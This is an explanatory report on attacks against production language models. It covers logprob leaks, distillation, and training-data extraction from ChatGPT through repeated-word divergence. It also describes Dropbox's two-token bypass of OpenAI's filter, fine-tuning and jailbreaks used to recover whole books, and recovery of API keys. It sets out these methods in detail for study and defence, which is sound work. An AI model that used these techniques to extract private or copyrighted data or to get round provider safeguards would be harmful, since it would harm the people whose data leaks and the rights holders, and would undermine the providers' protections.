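OpenAI's change did not address leaks that need only logprobs. One such leak reveals what number format a model uses for its logits. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, including Tramèr and Carlini, demonstrated it in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Developers often store numbers in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 to save memory and time, and they rarely disclose it.

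All the logprobs in one answer equal the logits minus the same constant. If a model could store only multiples of 0.25, the gaps between its logprobs would also be multiples of 0.25, and anyone could see that. Real number formats have small steps between small numbers and bigger steps between large ones, so the attacker has to find the constant first.

BF16, a common 16-bit format, has only 65,536 possible values. The attacker assumes that the first logit is one of these, which gives 65,536 candidates for the constant. They add each candidate to the other 19 logprobs and check whether BF16 can represent all the results, allowing for small rounding errors. All 20 numbers are very unlikely to fit by chance. The attacker tests the coarsest formats first, and if none fits, the logits are probably in 32-bit precision.

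Using this test, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 had 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had BF16 logits. They tried 100 prompts on each model, and at least 97% of the results agreed. The test sometimes confused two 8-bit formats with each other, and it covers only the logits, so other parts of the model may use a different precision. The researchers consider this a minor leak. A customer could use the test to catch a provider that switches to a cheaper format without saying so, and a provider could prevent the leak by adding random noise to the logprobs.

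Other researchers have found more uses for logprobs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the same low-dimensional structure as the stealing attack to recover hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company puts before every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes how customers can detect unannounced changes to a model by requesting one token at a time and tracking the average logprobs.

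How much does a list of 20 logprobs leave hidden? Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out an exact answer for a single answer from an API that returns the top K logits. No hidden token can have a higher logit than the last one on the list, and this caps the share of probability that the hidden tokens can have between them:

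U = (V − K) · e^τ / (Z + (V − K) · e^τ)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest logit on the list, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the listed logits. Suppose Z is 1, the exponential of the lowest listed logit is 0.0001, and 100,000 tokens are hidden. The exponentials of the hidden tokens' logits could then add up to as much as 10, so U is 10/11, or about 91%. Nie and colleagues measured an average U of 90.8% for a small Qwen model with a list of 20.

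OpenAI's API reveals more than this because it returns true logprobs. The customer can add up the listed probabilities and work out exactly how much probability belongs to the hidden tokens, but not how it is divided among them. For the same Qwen model, the hidden share was 17.6% on average. These limits apply to each answer separately. It remains an open question how much an attacker could learn by choosing prompts adaptively and combining thousands of answers.

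### Which models return logprobs in late 2026

OpenAI has since removed logprobs from some of its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Some models don't offer that setting, so they can't return logprobs. The guide implies that the others can when reasoning is off.

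| OpenAI model | Released in 2026 | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Not stated in the changelog |

OpenAI still seems to support logit bias on at least some models. The GPT-6 guide doesn't list it among the settings customers should remove, and OpenAI still has a help article on how to use it, with the same range of −100 to 100.

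GPT-6 Astra also no longer accepts a custom temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and the searches that work without logprobs rely on seeing that choice. If the model picks at random, the attacker has to repeat each query many times. Carlini and colleagues also warned in 2024 that a freely adjustable temperature might itself leak logits. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the changelog or the guide why it withdrew these settings, and the stealing attack may have had little to do with it.

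Google's Gemini 2.0 models still returned logprobs when Zhang and colleagues tested them. The researchers reported that by publication, the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer did. Withholding logprobs makes the stealing attack harder, but it also ends the cheap monitoring they allowed.

### Distillation, the rival threat

Hiding logprobs does much less to stop someone from copying a model's abilities. Nie and colleagues showed this with a small Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to teach the new skill to a copy of the original model, giving it different kinds of access to the fine-tuned one.

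The copy gained 12% of the improvement when trained on only the top logits for each question, 56% with all the logits, and 96% (a score of about 43%) with the improved model's written solutions. With all the logits, the copy learned to match the improved model's probabilities almost perfectly but still lacked much of the skill, presumably because it was trained on probabilities for the questions but not for the steps of a solution. The experiment used one small model, and the copy started from the same base as the improved model, an advantage a competitor wouldn't have. In a similar experiment with programming, both logit methods transferred 44% to 46% of the improvement, and written answers again transferred almost all of it.

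An API provider has to return the written answers it sells, but it can withhold the model's reasoning. However, research that Schneier quoted in September 2026 showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through a flaw that the researchers disclosed before publishing.

Commercial distillation is already happening on a large scale. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has reported campaigns in which distillers used many accounts to collect Claude's answers, concentrating on reasoning, coding and tool use.

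The defences against distillation have much the same weaknesses as those against parameter stealing. A provider can distort its answers, but this also makes them worse for honest customers. It can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that may show up in the copied model, but this only helps to prove the copying afterwards. It can also look for suspicious accounts, but a distiller can open hundreds of accounts that each look normal.

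Diao and colleagues propose a way to make the extra accounts less useful. A model's answers vary because the software uses random numbers to pick tokens. Their scheme would have the provider derive these numbers from a secret key, the topic of the question, and how many times the account has asked about that topic. A customer with one account would get answers as varied as before. But if 50 accounts each asked the same question as their first on that topic, they would all get the same answer, and the distiller would have paid for 49 duplicates. In the simplest version of the scheme, the theoretical bound on the copied model's error is about seven times as large with 50 accounts as it would be with independent answers.

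In tests with a large Qwen model as the teacher, three smaller models did worse at mathematics and programming when distilled under the scheme than after ordinary distillation. The scheme is weaker against a distiller whose accounts all ask about different things, and it can't stop one who collects answers slowly through a few accounts.

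## How was training data extracted from ChatGPT?

Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After several hundred repetitions, it began producing unrelated text instead, a small part of which matched web pages word for word. With $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 passages of training data. They spent most of their effort checking that the text came from the training set, which OpenAI keeps secret, and estimating how much more training data the model could produce.

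### Two definitions of memorization

Memorized text is *extractable* if someone without the training data can get the model to produce it, and *discoverable* if the model produces it when given the words that came before it in the training data. Researchers had treated discoverable memorization as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract.

Before 2023 there was a huge gap between the two measures. Many models discoverably memorized roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of context. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, cites at least 1% for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The best-known extraction attack, on GPT-2, had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr and colleagues found that the attacks already worked, and that the gap existed mostly because nobody had been able to check enough of the output. The other possible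 explanation was that real training text was a far better prompt than anything an attacker could think of.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues confirmed 604 memorized passages from GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), with OpenAI's help in searching the real training data. Some appeared in only one training document. In January 2023, several of the same researchers attacked image generators in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures from each, and suspected memorization where at least ten were nearly identical. They found 94 near-copies of training images by measuring pixel distance, and a few more by eye. On Google's Imagen, 1,000 captions yielded 23 near-copies. In later experiments covered by the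 survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), removing duplicates from the training data reduced this kind of memorization.

### The 50-token test

Nasr and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the output contained a run of at least 50 tokens (about 38 English words) that appeared word for word in the training data. To choose this threshold, they looked for overlaps between RedPajama, one of the largest open training datasets, and news articles written after it was created. Such articles can match older text only by chance or by quoting it. Excluding direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. They also ignored strings that carry little information, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers. Setting the threshold at 40 or 100 tokens changed the totals but left the comparisons between models much the same.

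Running this test on billions of tokens of output requires a very fast search, and the team used a suffix array for it. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six of them, which in alphabetical order are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Any string that occurs in "banana" is the beginning of one of these suffixes. To look for "nan", a program goes to the middle of the sorted list, checks whether "nan" would come earlier or later, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. The array stores only the suffixes' starting positions (here 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, counting from zero).

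The method works equally well on a whole dataset joined into one long text. Each step halves the number of candidates, so about 43 steps are enough to search nine trillion characters.

For models with a secret training set, the team searched a substitute. They merged four large public datasets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into nine terabytes of text, most of it from the web. The suffix array indexing this text took up 45 terabytes. No single machine could hold that in memory, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the index and running every search in the paper took three weeks on one large cloud machine.

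### Nine open models

The team began with nine models whose developers had published the weights and the training data, so the team could check every match directly. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, much as in the GPT-2 attack, until it had generated one billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output memorized | Distinct 50-token strings |
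|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo (GPT-J) | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 1.4 | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 6.9 | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
| RedPajama | 3 | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

Within each family, the larger models produced more distinct memorized strings. The share of output that is memorized is a less reliable measure of leakage, because a model that repeated the same licence text a million times would score high while revealing almost nothing. Size doesn't explain the differences between families, since the 3-billion-parameter RedPajama model leaked far more than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Surprisingly, the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorized text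 slightly more often than the other Pythia models, and the team suspected that the deduplication had been too coarse.

They then used the nine-terabyte collection to test models whose weights or outputs were available but whose training data was not. One of these was GPT-2, where they found 165,628 distinct strings, compared with 604 before. The attack was essentially the same, except that a computer now did the checking.

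To compare the two definitions on GPT-J, the team took 16,647 passages that an earlier study had tested for discoverable memorization and searched for them in several hundred billion tokens of the model's output.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

An attacker who knew nothing about the training data would therefore have recovered 36% of the discoverable passages. The 618 passages in the top right count against the idea that discoverable memorization is an upper limit. The earlier study probably missed them because it always used the model's most likely next token, and the model sometimes reproduces a passage only when tokens are picked at random.

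### Estimating the total

The number of memorized strings found depends on how many queries researchers make. Pythia-1.4B yielded more than GPT-J at first, but its new strings became rarer sooner, and GPT-J overtook it. To compare models fairly, Nasr and colleagues needed to estimate how many memorized strings each would produce with unlimited queries.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. In mark-and-recapture, they catch, mark and release N fish, then later catch K fish and count the L that are marked. The share of marked fish in the whole lake should be the same as in the second catch, L/K, so they estimate that the lake holds NK/L fish.

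This estimate assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Suppose a lake holds 100 bold fish, which swim into every net, and 10,000 shy ones, of which each catch takes 500 at random. Each catch then has 600 fish. The second contains all 100 bold fish again and about 25 of the shy ones marked earlier, so L is 125 and the estimate is 600 × 600 / 125 = 2,880, far below the 10,100 fish in the lake. A model likewise produces some memorized strings far more often than others. The common ones keep turning up, which makes the estimate of the total too low.

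The team instead used a method based on the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses how often each string has appeared so far to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If most strings have appeared only once, many more probably haven't been seen yet. The team simulated a draw with these probabilities, updated the counts, and repeated the process to project how many different strings a much larger sample would contain.

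The Good-Turing estimate is still too low when there is little data. The estimate for GPT-J from the first billion tokens of output was 3.6 million distinct memorized strings, but the team had already found over 30 million after generating 500 times as much text. They estimated that GPT-J can reproduce nearly a gigabyte of text and that storing it takes about 10% of the model's capacity.

### Why ChatGPT looked private

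The attack on open models gives the model a fragment of text and lets it continue. ChatGPT's software wraps each message in a chat format, so the model writes an assistant's reply instead of simply continuing the customer's text. When the team asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to repeat a random snippet and continue it, the model typically copied the snippet and then offered to help.

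In 50 million tokens of such replies, only 0.02% of tokens belonged to a 50-token match with the nine-terabyte collection. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a rate of 0.031%, about one and a half times ChatGPT's, which contradicts Nasr and colleagues' statement that ChatGPT looked 50 times more private than any earlier model. The more telling comparison is with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably similar OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions but not to chat. Its rate was 0.85%, about 40 times ChatGPT's.

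Either gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized very little, or it had memorized plenty and its tuning kept the text from coming out.

### Repeating one word

Milad Nasr noticed in July 2023 that ChatGPT produced strange text when told to repeat a word. Other people independently found the same behaviour in early August. Like the team at first, they didn't realise that some of the text was training data.

The researchers say a model *diverges* when it starts a repetitive task correctly, then abandons it and keeps writing. Most of what ChatGPT wrote after diverging was nonsense. But roughly 3% of its output matched the web collection, which was 150 times the share with the ordinary prompts and about three times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

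The most effective words produced over 100 times as much memorized text as the least effective, partly because they caused divergence more often and partly because the text that followed was more often memorized. Words of two or more tokens never worked. ChatGPT either kept repeating them or replied that there was no point.

### What $200 bought

Over 93% of the memorized strings appeared only once in the output, which suggests that the team had seen only a small part of what the model had memorized. The longest string, from a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long, and several hundred were longer than 1,000. The memorized text included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, the abstract of an article in *Nature*, fragments of JavaScript, and a bitcoin address.

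The team searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for names, birthdays, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and checked whether these also appeared in the web collection. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs.

In 2025, Nasr, Rando and colleagues published a revised version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, at the ICLR conference, with Javier Rando of ETH Zurich sharing first authorship. They counted only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5% of the divergent outputs. They also reported 27,171 examples for the same $200, although their introduction still gives the older figure of more than 10,000.

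These counts are probably too low, because the nine-terabyte collection doesn't contain everything OpenAI trained on. To see how much the search was missing, the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in the collection. Part of the difference may be because the manual search also accepted nearly identical text.

Nasr and colleagues also estimated how much someone with more money could have extracted. The Good-Turing method gave at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token strings, but they advised against relying on this. The method had needed about 500 million extracted examples to give a good estimate for GPT-J, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. They instead compared growth curves, which showed ChatGPT producing new memorized strings faster than any open model, with little sign of slowing down. If its curve eventually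 flattened the way GPT-J's did, the total would be hundreds of millions of strings, or about a gigabyte of text. There is strong evidence that far more than 10,000 examples could be extracted, but the gigabyte figure is an order-of-magnitude guess based on one much smaller model.

A real attacker would also have to separate memorized text from the nonsense around it. The team tried a score that Carlini and colleagues had used on GPT-2, which compares how predictable a passage is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Text that the model predicts well but the program compresses poorly is probably memorized. The best version of this method was right 67% of the time on GPT-2. On ChatGPT's output, the method was right a little over 30% of the time, judged by the Google search, so an attacker would still have had to sift through a lot of invented text.

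### Common phrases or invention?

A reader might suspect that the matches were stock phrases or that the personal details were fictitious, because language models write conventional prose and make things up.

Stock phrases rarely run to 50 tokens, which is 150 to 200 characters. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied much shorter overlaps, of 50 characters or more, in chat models' answers to ordinary requests. They compared these answers with stories, explanations and film reviews that people had written on the same topics. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text overlapped with text on the web, depending on the model. The median was zero for all three kinds of human text. Human film reviews averaged over 7%, but Aerni and colleagues traced this to reviewers who had plagiarised.

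They also asked models for news articles about events from before and after the end of their training data. The articles about earlier events overlapped with text on the web almost twice as much, which suggests that the overlap didn't come only from the conventions of news writing. Long matches were rare in ordinary use, with only about 2.5% of the models' texts containing one of at least 100 characters.

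Some of the strings from ChatGPT, such as web addresses containing long random codes, would be practically impossible to produce by chance. The team also checked the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, and in 85.8% of them the details were real. The rest may have been made up or come from pages missing from the collection.

The objection has some force as to how serious the leak was. The extracted text included software licences, copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries. ChatGPT had certainly memorized these, but thousands of websites carry the same text and its release harms nobody. A match also shows only that a passage was on the web, not which copy of it OpenAI used.

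### Why repetition makes a model diverge

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues could only hypothesize about why the attack worked. Developers usually join many documents together for training and put a special marker between them, so the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. The team suspected that a long run of one token has a similar effect, so that the model stops following the instruction and begins a new document, as a base model would. They couldn't look inside ChatGPT, but in LLaMA 7B they found that as a token was repeated, its internal vectors grew more like those of the marker that opens a text.

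They also measured how likely gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was to keep repeating a word. After 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller explanation, based on open Llama and Mistral models. Language models direct a large share of their attention at the first token of any text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. It seems to absorb attention the model doesn't need elsewhere, and it helps keep the model's output fluent.

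Yona and colleagues traced how the sink arises. The first attention layer marks the first token. In a later layer, a single neuron responds to the mark by adding very large values to that token's hidden state, and these values attract attention in every subsequent layer.

Repeating a word interferes with how the model identifies the first token. An attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. For the first token, that average contains only the token itself. After a short instruction and 500 copies of the same word, the average is also almost exactly that one word. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the model's internal representation of the last copy approaches that of the word standing alone. The first layer then marks the copies as if each were the first token, so they all become attention sinks and the model departs from its task. When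 the researchers switched off the responsible neurons in LLaMA-2, the abnormally large values shrank.

This explains why models diverge, but not why ChatGPT then output its training data. All 12 open models in the 2025 version of the extraction paper diverged, and Pythia-1.4B did so in 85% of attempts. But the two Pythia models diverged into memorized text less than 0.05% of the time, and LLaMA 65B less than 0.14%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but $113 worth of queries produced text from only 23 training documents.

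The team's best guess is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times. Companies that serve a model to millions of people often train a smaller one for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Good text is limited, so longer training means more passes over the same pages. In the team's tests on models trained for one to 44 passes, more passes led to more extractable text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained gpt-3.5-turbo, so outsiders can't check this.

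### The fine-tuning attack

Another experiment from 2023 showed how thoroughly chat tuning had hidden the memorized text. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and ran the standard test for discoverable memorization, giving the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. gpt-3.5-turbo completed only 3.5% of the passages, though it had produced all of them before. The instruct model, which had not been used in the extraction, completed 75%.

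The instruct model could also reproduce the same passages, which suggests that both models memorized them in pretraining and that later tuning did not erase them. A company could therefore run the usual test on its chat model and wrongly conclude that it had memorized little.

If the tuning hides the text, an attacker can try to undo the tuning. OpenAI sells a service that lets customers train its models further on their own examples. In the attack added to the 2025 version, the researchers used this service to turn chat models back into models that just continue a text. This cost at most $30 per model.

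Fine-tuning worked better than the repeated-word attack. More than a fifth of the fine-tuned models' answers contained memorized text, and the attack succeeded on GPT-4, where repetition had failed. Fine-tuning also let the researchers choose which text to try to extract, which repetition did not. Because a fine-tuned model continues the text it receives, they could give it the opening of a particular book or news article. For a small share of the books they tried, the model continued with the exact words of the original.

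The researchers checked whether the model was just repeating their fine-tuning examples and found almost no overlap. When they tried the attack on Meta's open LLaMA-2 chat models, it recovered some memorized text, but less than the untuned versions of those models emit, so stronger attacks may exist. OpenAI had by then blocked the repeated-word attack. The researchers expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to block because preventing it might require significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

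## What did OpenAI change after the extraction attack, and can memorized text still be recovered?

OpenAI blocked the repeated-word prompts that had made ChatGPT diverge, and extended the block after engineers at Dropbox found a way around it. Its later models still contain memorized text. By 2026, researchers had recovered nearly complete novels from commercial models, using methods that don't rely on repeated words.

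### The first filter

Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023. He and his colleagues recognised the text as training data only on 31 July, when their first analysis matched long runs of the output to The Pile, a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November. At that point, they believed the attack was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo because it had not worked on any other production model they tried.

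Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from people who tried the attack again. ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a possible violation of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes its reporter's tests through OpenAI's API, where GPT-3.5 repeated the word endlessly and leaked nothing, while GPT-4 blocked the request. GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud still drifted into unrelated text, but the reporter couldn't confirm that this was training data. Microsoft may have been running an older version, or OpenAI may have put its fix in software around the model that Azure didn't use.

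The most detailed account is *Bye Bye Bye*, by Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two security engineers at Dropbox. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a word, or can fill the prompt with copies of the word. OpenAI's filter rejected the second kind of prompt if it repeated a single token enough times. Breitenbach and Wood observed this on 4 January 2024. *Bye Bye Bye* says in one passage that the filtering began before the extraction paper's release, and in another that it began afterward.

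### The gap that Dropbox found

Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, encountered a form of this problem before the academics did. In April 2023, its engineers found that long repeated sequences in a prompt could make a model ignore its instructions and produce strange text. They thought the model had made the text up, but after Nasr and colleagues published their findings, they suspected that some of it was training data.

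In January 2024, the researchers filled prompts with a repeated two-token phrase instead of a single token, and the filter let these through. GPT-3.5 responded with text from the documentation of a programming tool. Four of its sentences shared 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens with the original page. All four fell short of the 50-token test that Nasr and colleagues used, but four close matches to the same page are unlikely to be a coincidence.

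GPT-4 diverged too, and produced twelve verses of the Book of Genesis in wording very close to one particular modern translation. This showed that OpenAI's stronger model had the same weakness, which the original team had not found in GPT-4. The result didn't appear every time, and the leaked passage was harmless.

Nasr and colleagues had reported that the attack never worked with words of two or more tokens, but they had asked ChatGPT to repeat the word, whereas Dropbox put the repetitions in the prompt. Anyone relying on the paper would have thought it enough to filter repeated single tokens, and Breitenbach and Wood suggest that OpenAI's filter followed the paper's emphasis on them.

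Dropbox reported the variant on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed that the engineers had extracted training data from both models, and by 29 January OpenAI was also blocking repeated phrases. The engineers had also found that some requests for endless repetition made GPT-4 run for more than ten minutes, which an attacker could use to tie up the service. OpenAI added a time limit but didn't confirm the finding as a bug.

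The extraction team had warned in November that such a filter would stop one exploit without fixing divergence or memorization. Within six weeks, Dropbox's variant confirmed that the filter had not fixed divergence. The repair took five days, so patches of this kind are quick and easy to make, but each one covers only prompts that somebody has already reported.

### Whether training changed

A more fundamental fix would make models memorize less. Developers can remove duplicate documents from the training data, since models memorize repeated text more readily, and they can filter out personal details. The accounts by Dropbox, 404 Media and The Decoder describe filters, warnings and a time limit at OpenAI, but they don't mention changes of this kind. Nasr and colleagues noted that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests related to extracting training data. Refusal training, however,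 leaves the memorized text in the model.

Developers' reports on new frontier models commonly include the standard test for discoverable memorization, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), though chat tuning can hide most of the memorization this test is meant to detect.

The available methods offer no guarantee either. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, class deduplication, further tuning and output filters as heuristic defences, which may help but come with no proof. Many researchers recommend differential privacy instead, a way of training that mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the model. Liu, Evans and Xiong show that even this doesn't prevent extraction. The limit applies to how much *more* likely someone is to reconstruct a text with the model than without it:

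p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Here p is the chance of reconstructing the text from the model, p₀ is the chance of guessing it without the model, ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is negligible. If the text is a random password with a p₀ of one in a billion, p can be at most about three in a billion. But if p₀ is 30%, as it might be for a line from a famous book, p can be as high as 54%. The guarantee therefore protects secrets much better than it protects well-known copyrighted text.

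Liu, Evans and Xiong propose directly measuring how many queries extraction takes. An API meets their standard for a given value of b if an attacker would need at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of a chosen length. If b is 20, that is about a million queries.

### Whole books from production models

Ahmed and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get past refusal training. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

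| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

The count included only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The longest string extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was only several hundred words.

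The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, most of which they chose because an open Llama model had memorized them heavily, and most runs still recovered 10% or less. Claude produced more than 94% of four books, two of them in copyright (the Harry Potter novel and *1984*). As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late to be in any model's training data, and all four models failed to continue even its opening.

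GPT-4.1 was the best at withholding text. Jailbreaking it usually took between ten and a thousand times as many attempts as jailbreaking Claude, and it stopped at the end of the first chapter. It may have memorized less or refused more reliably. Ahmed and colleagues caution against concluding that it memorized less, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have produced.

The team notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers don't attribute this to their work. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

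### What fine-tuning brings back

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning could turn a chat model back into one that continues text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that a fine-tuned model can reproduce memorized text without being given its opening words. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a company selling writing software might legitimately do. When given summaries of scenes from other books, the models reproduced stretches of those books verbatim, sometimes more than 460 words at a time.

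The choice of author for fine-tuning hardly mattered. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced books by more than 30 unrelated authors, and Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well. Machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real literature reactivates text memorized in pretraining.

Their finding that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books needs careful interpretation. They sampled 100 answers for each scene and counted a word as recovered if any answer contained it within a match of at least five words. Five-word matches are common in ordinary English, but control tests with unrelated books showed that chance would produce much lower coverage than they found. Across all the tests on unrelated authors, coverage averaged 49%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the text, were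 in runs of more than 50 words. For a few books, much more of the text appeared in runs of that length, including 69% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o.

The comparison with the chat models before fine-tuning is more persuasive than the headline result. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7%, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta has published both its base model and its chat version. The base model's coverage reached 92%, with one run of 2,680 words. Meta's tuning had cut coverage to 10–25%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to 50–80%. Outsiders can't run this comparison on OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o's behaviour fits the same pattern.

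Liu and colleagues also suspect that the companies trained on complete pirated books, because 80 of their 81 test books appear in two well-known pirate collections. About 90% of the longest extracted passages had no exact match in two large web datasets. But only 13% had no match when they ignored capitals and punctuation, which suggests that much of this text was on the open web in slightly different form.

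Google has a further safeguard, which sometimes made Gemini return an empty answer with a notice naming the book and stating that it had stopped to avoid recitation. A filter like this checks the output, so it doesn't depend on recognising a suspicious prompt. Google's safeguard lowered some of Gemini's scores in the fine-tuning study, but both research groups still extracted long passages from the model.

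### Passwords in code

Coding models learn from public software, where programmers sometimes leave API keys, the passwords that programs use to access paid services. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such keys from models that return only text. They first planted keys in three small open models, 100 for each of five services, and recovered 35 to 49 per hundred on average. These rates overstate the danger because they had fine-tuned the models on the keys. Most of the possible keys the method produced were also false, and even for the two services where it was most accurate, only about a quarter were real.

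They then used the method on three deployed models and reported six keys, three from a Qwen model, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3. Each matched a key on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the models are very unlikely to have invented them. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test whether the keys still worked. An attacker could have found these six by searching GitHub. The greater worry is that a model could reproduce a key after its owner has deleted it from the web, but the study doesn't include a confirmed example of that. It also doesn't give a success rate for the deployed models, so it doesn't show how often they leak keys.

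### Copying without an attack

Developers have argued that extracting text breaks the rules of the service, and that models otherwise rarely reproduce training data. ETH Zurich researchers tested the second claim using ordinary requests and found that models' answers overlapped with text on the web more than most human writing did.

The amount of copied text depended heavily on the request. Aerni and colleagues used 3,696 prompts across 15 tasks and found that explanatory writing contained three to ten times as much as creative writing. In encyclopedia-style articles, an average of over 27% of the text matched text on the web. The rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations from two public collections, so the researchers' choice of prompts doesn't explain the result.

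Many of these matches are stock phrases, and the developers are right that long ones are rare. About one answer in 10,000 contained a copied string of 1,000 characters or more. The longest match came from a plain request for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Asking the models to be original reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional long copies. A user who publishes such an answer may be copying someone's work without knowing it. The study covered models from 2024, and only a new test could show whether current ones copy less.

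### Memorization in court

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar statement. Whether models store copies matters under copyright law because making a copy without permission can be an infringement even if nobody ever sees it.

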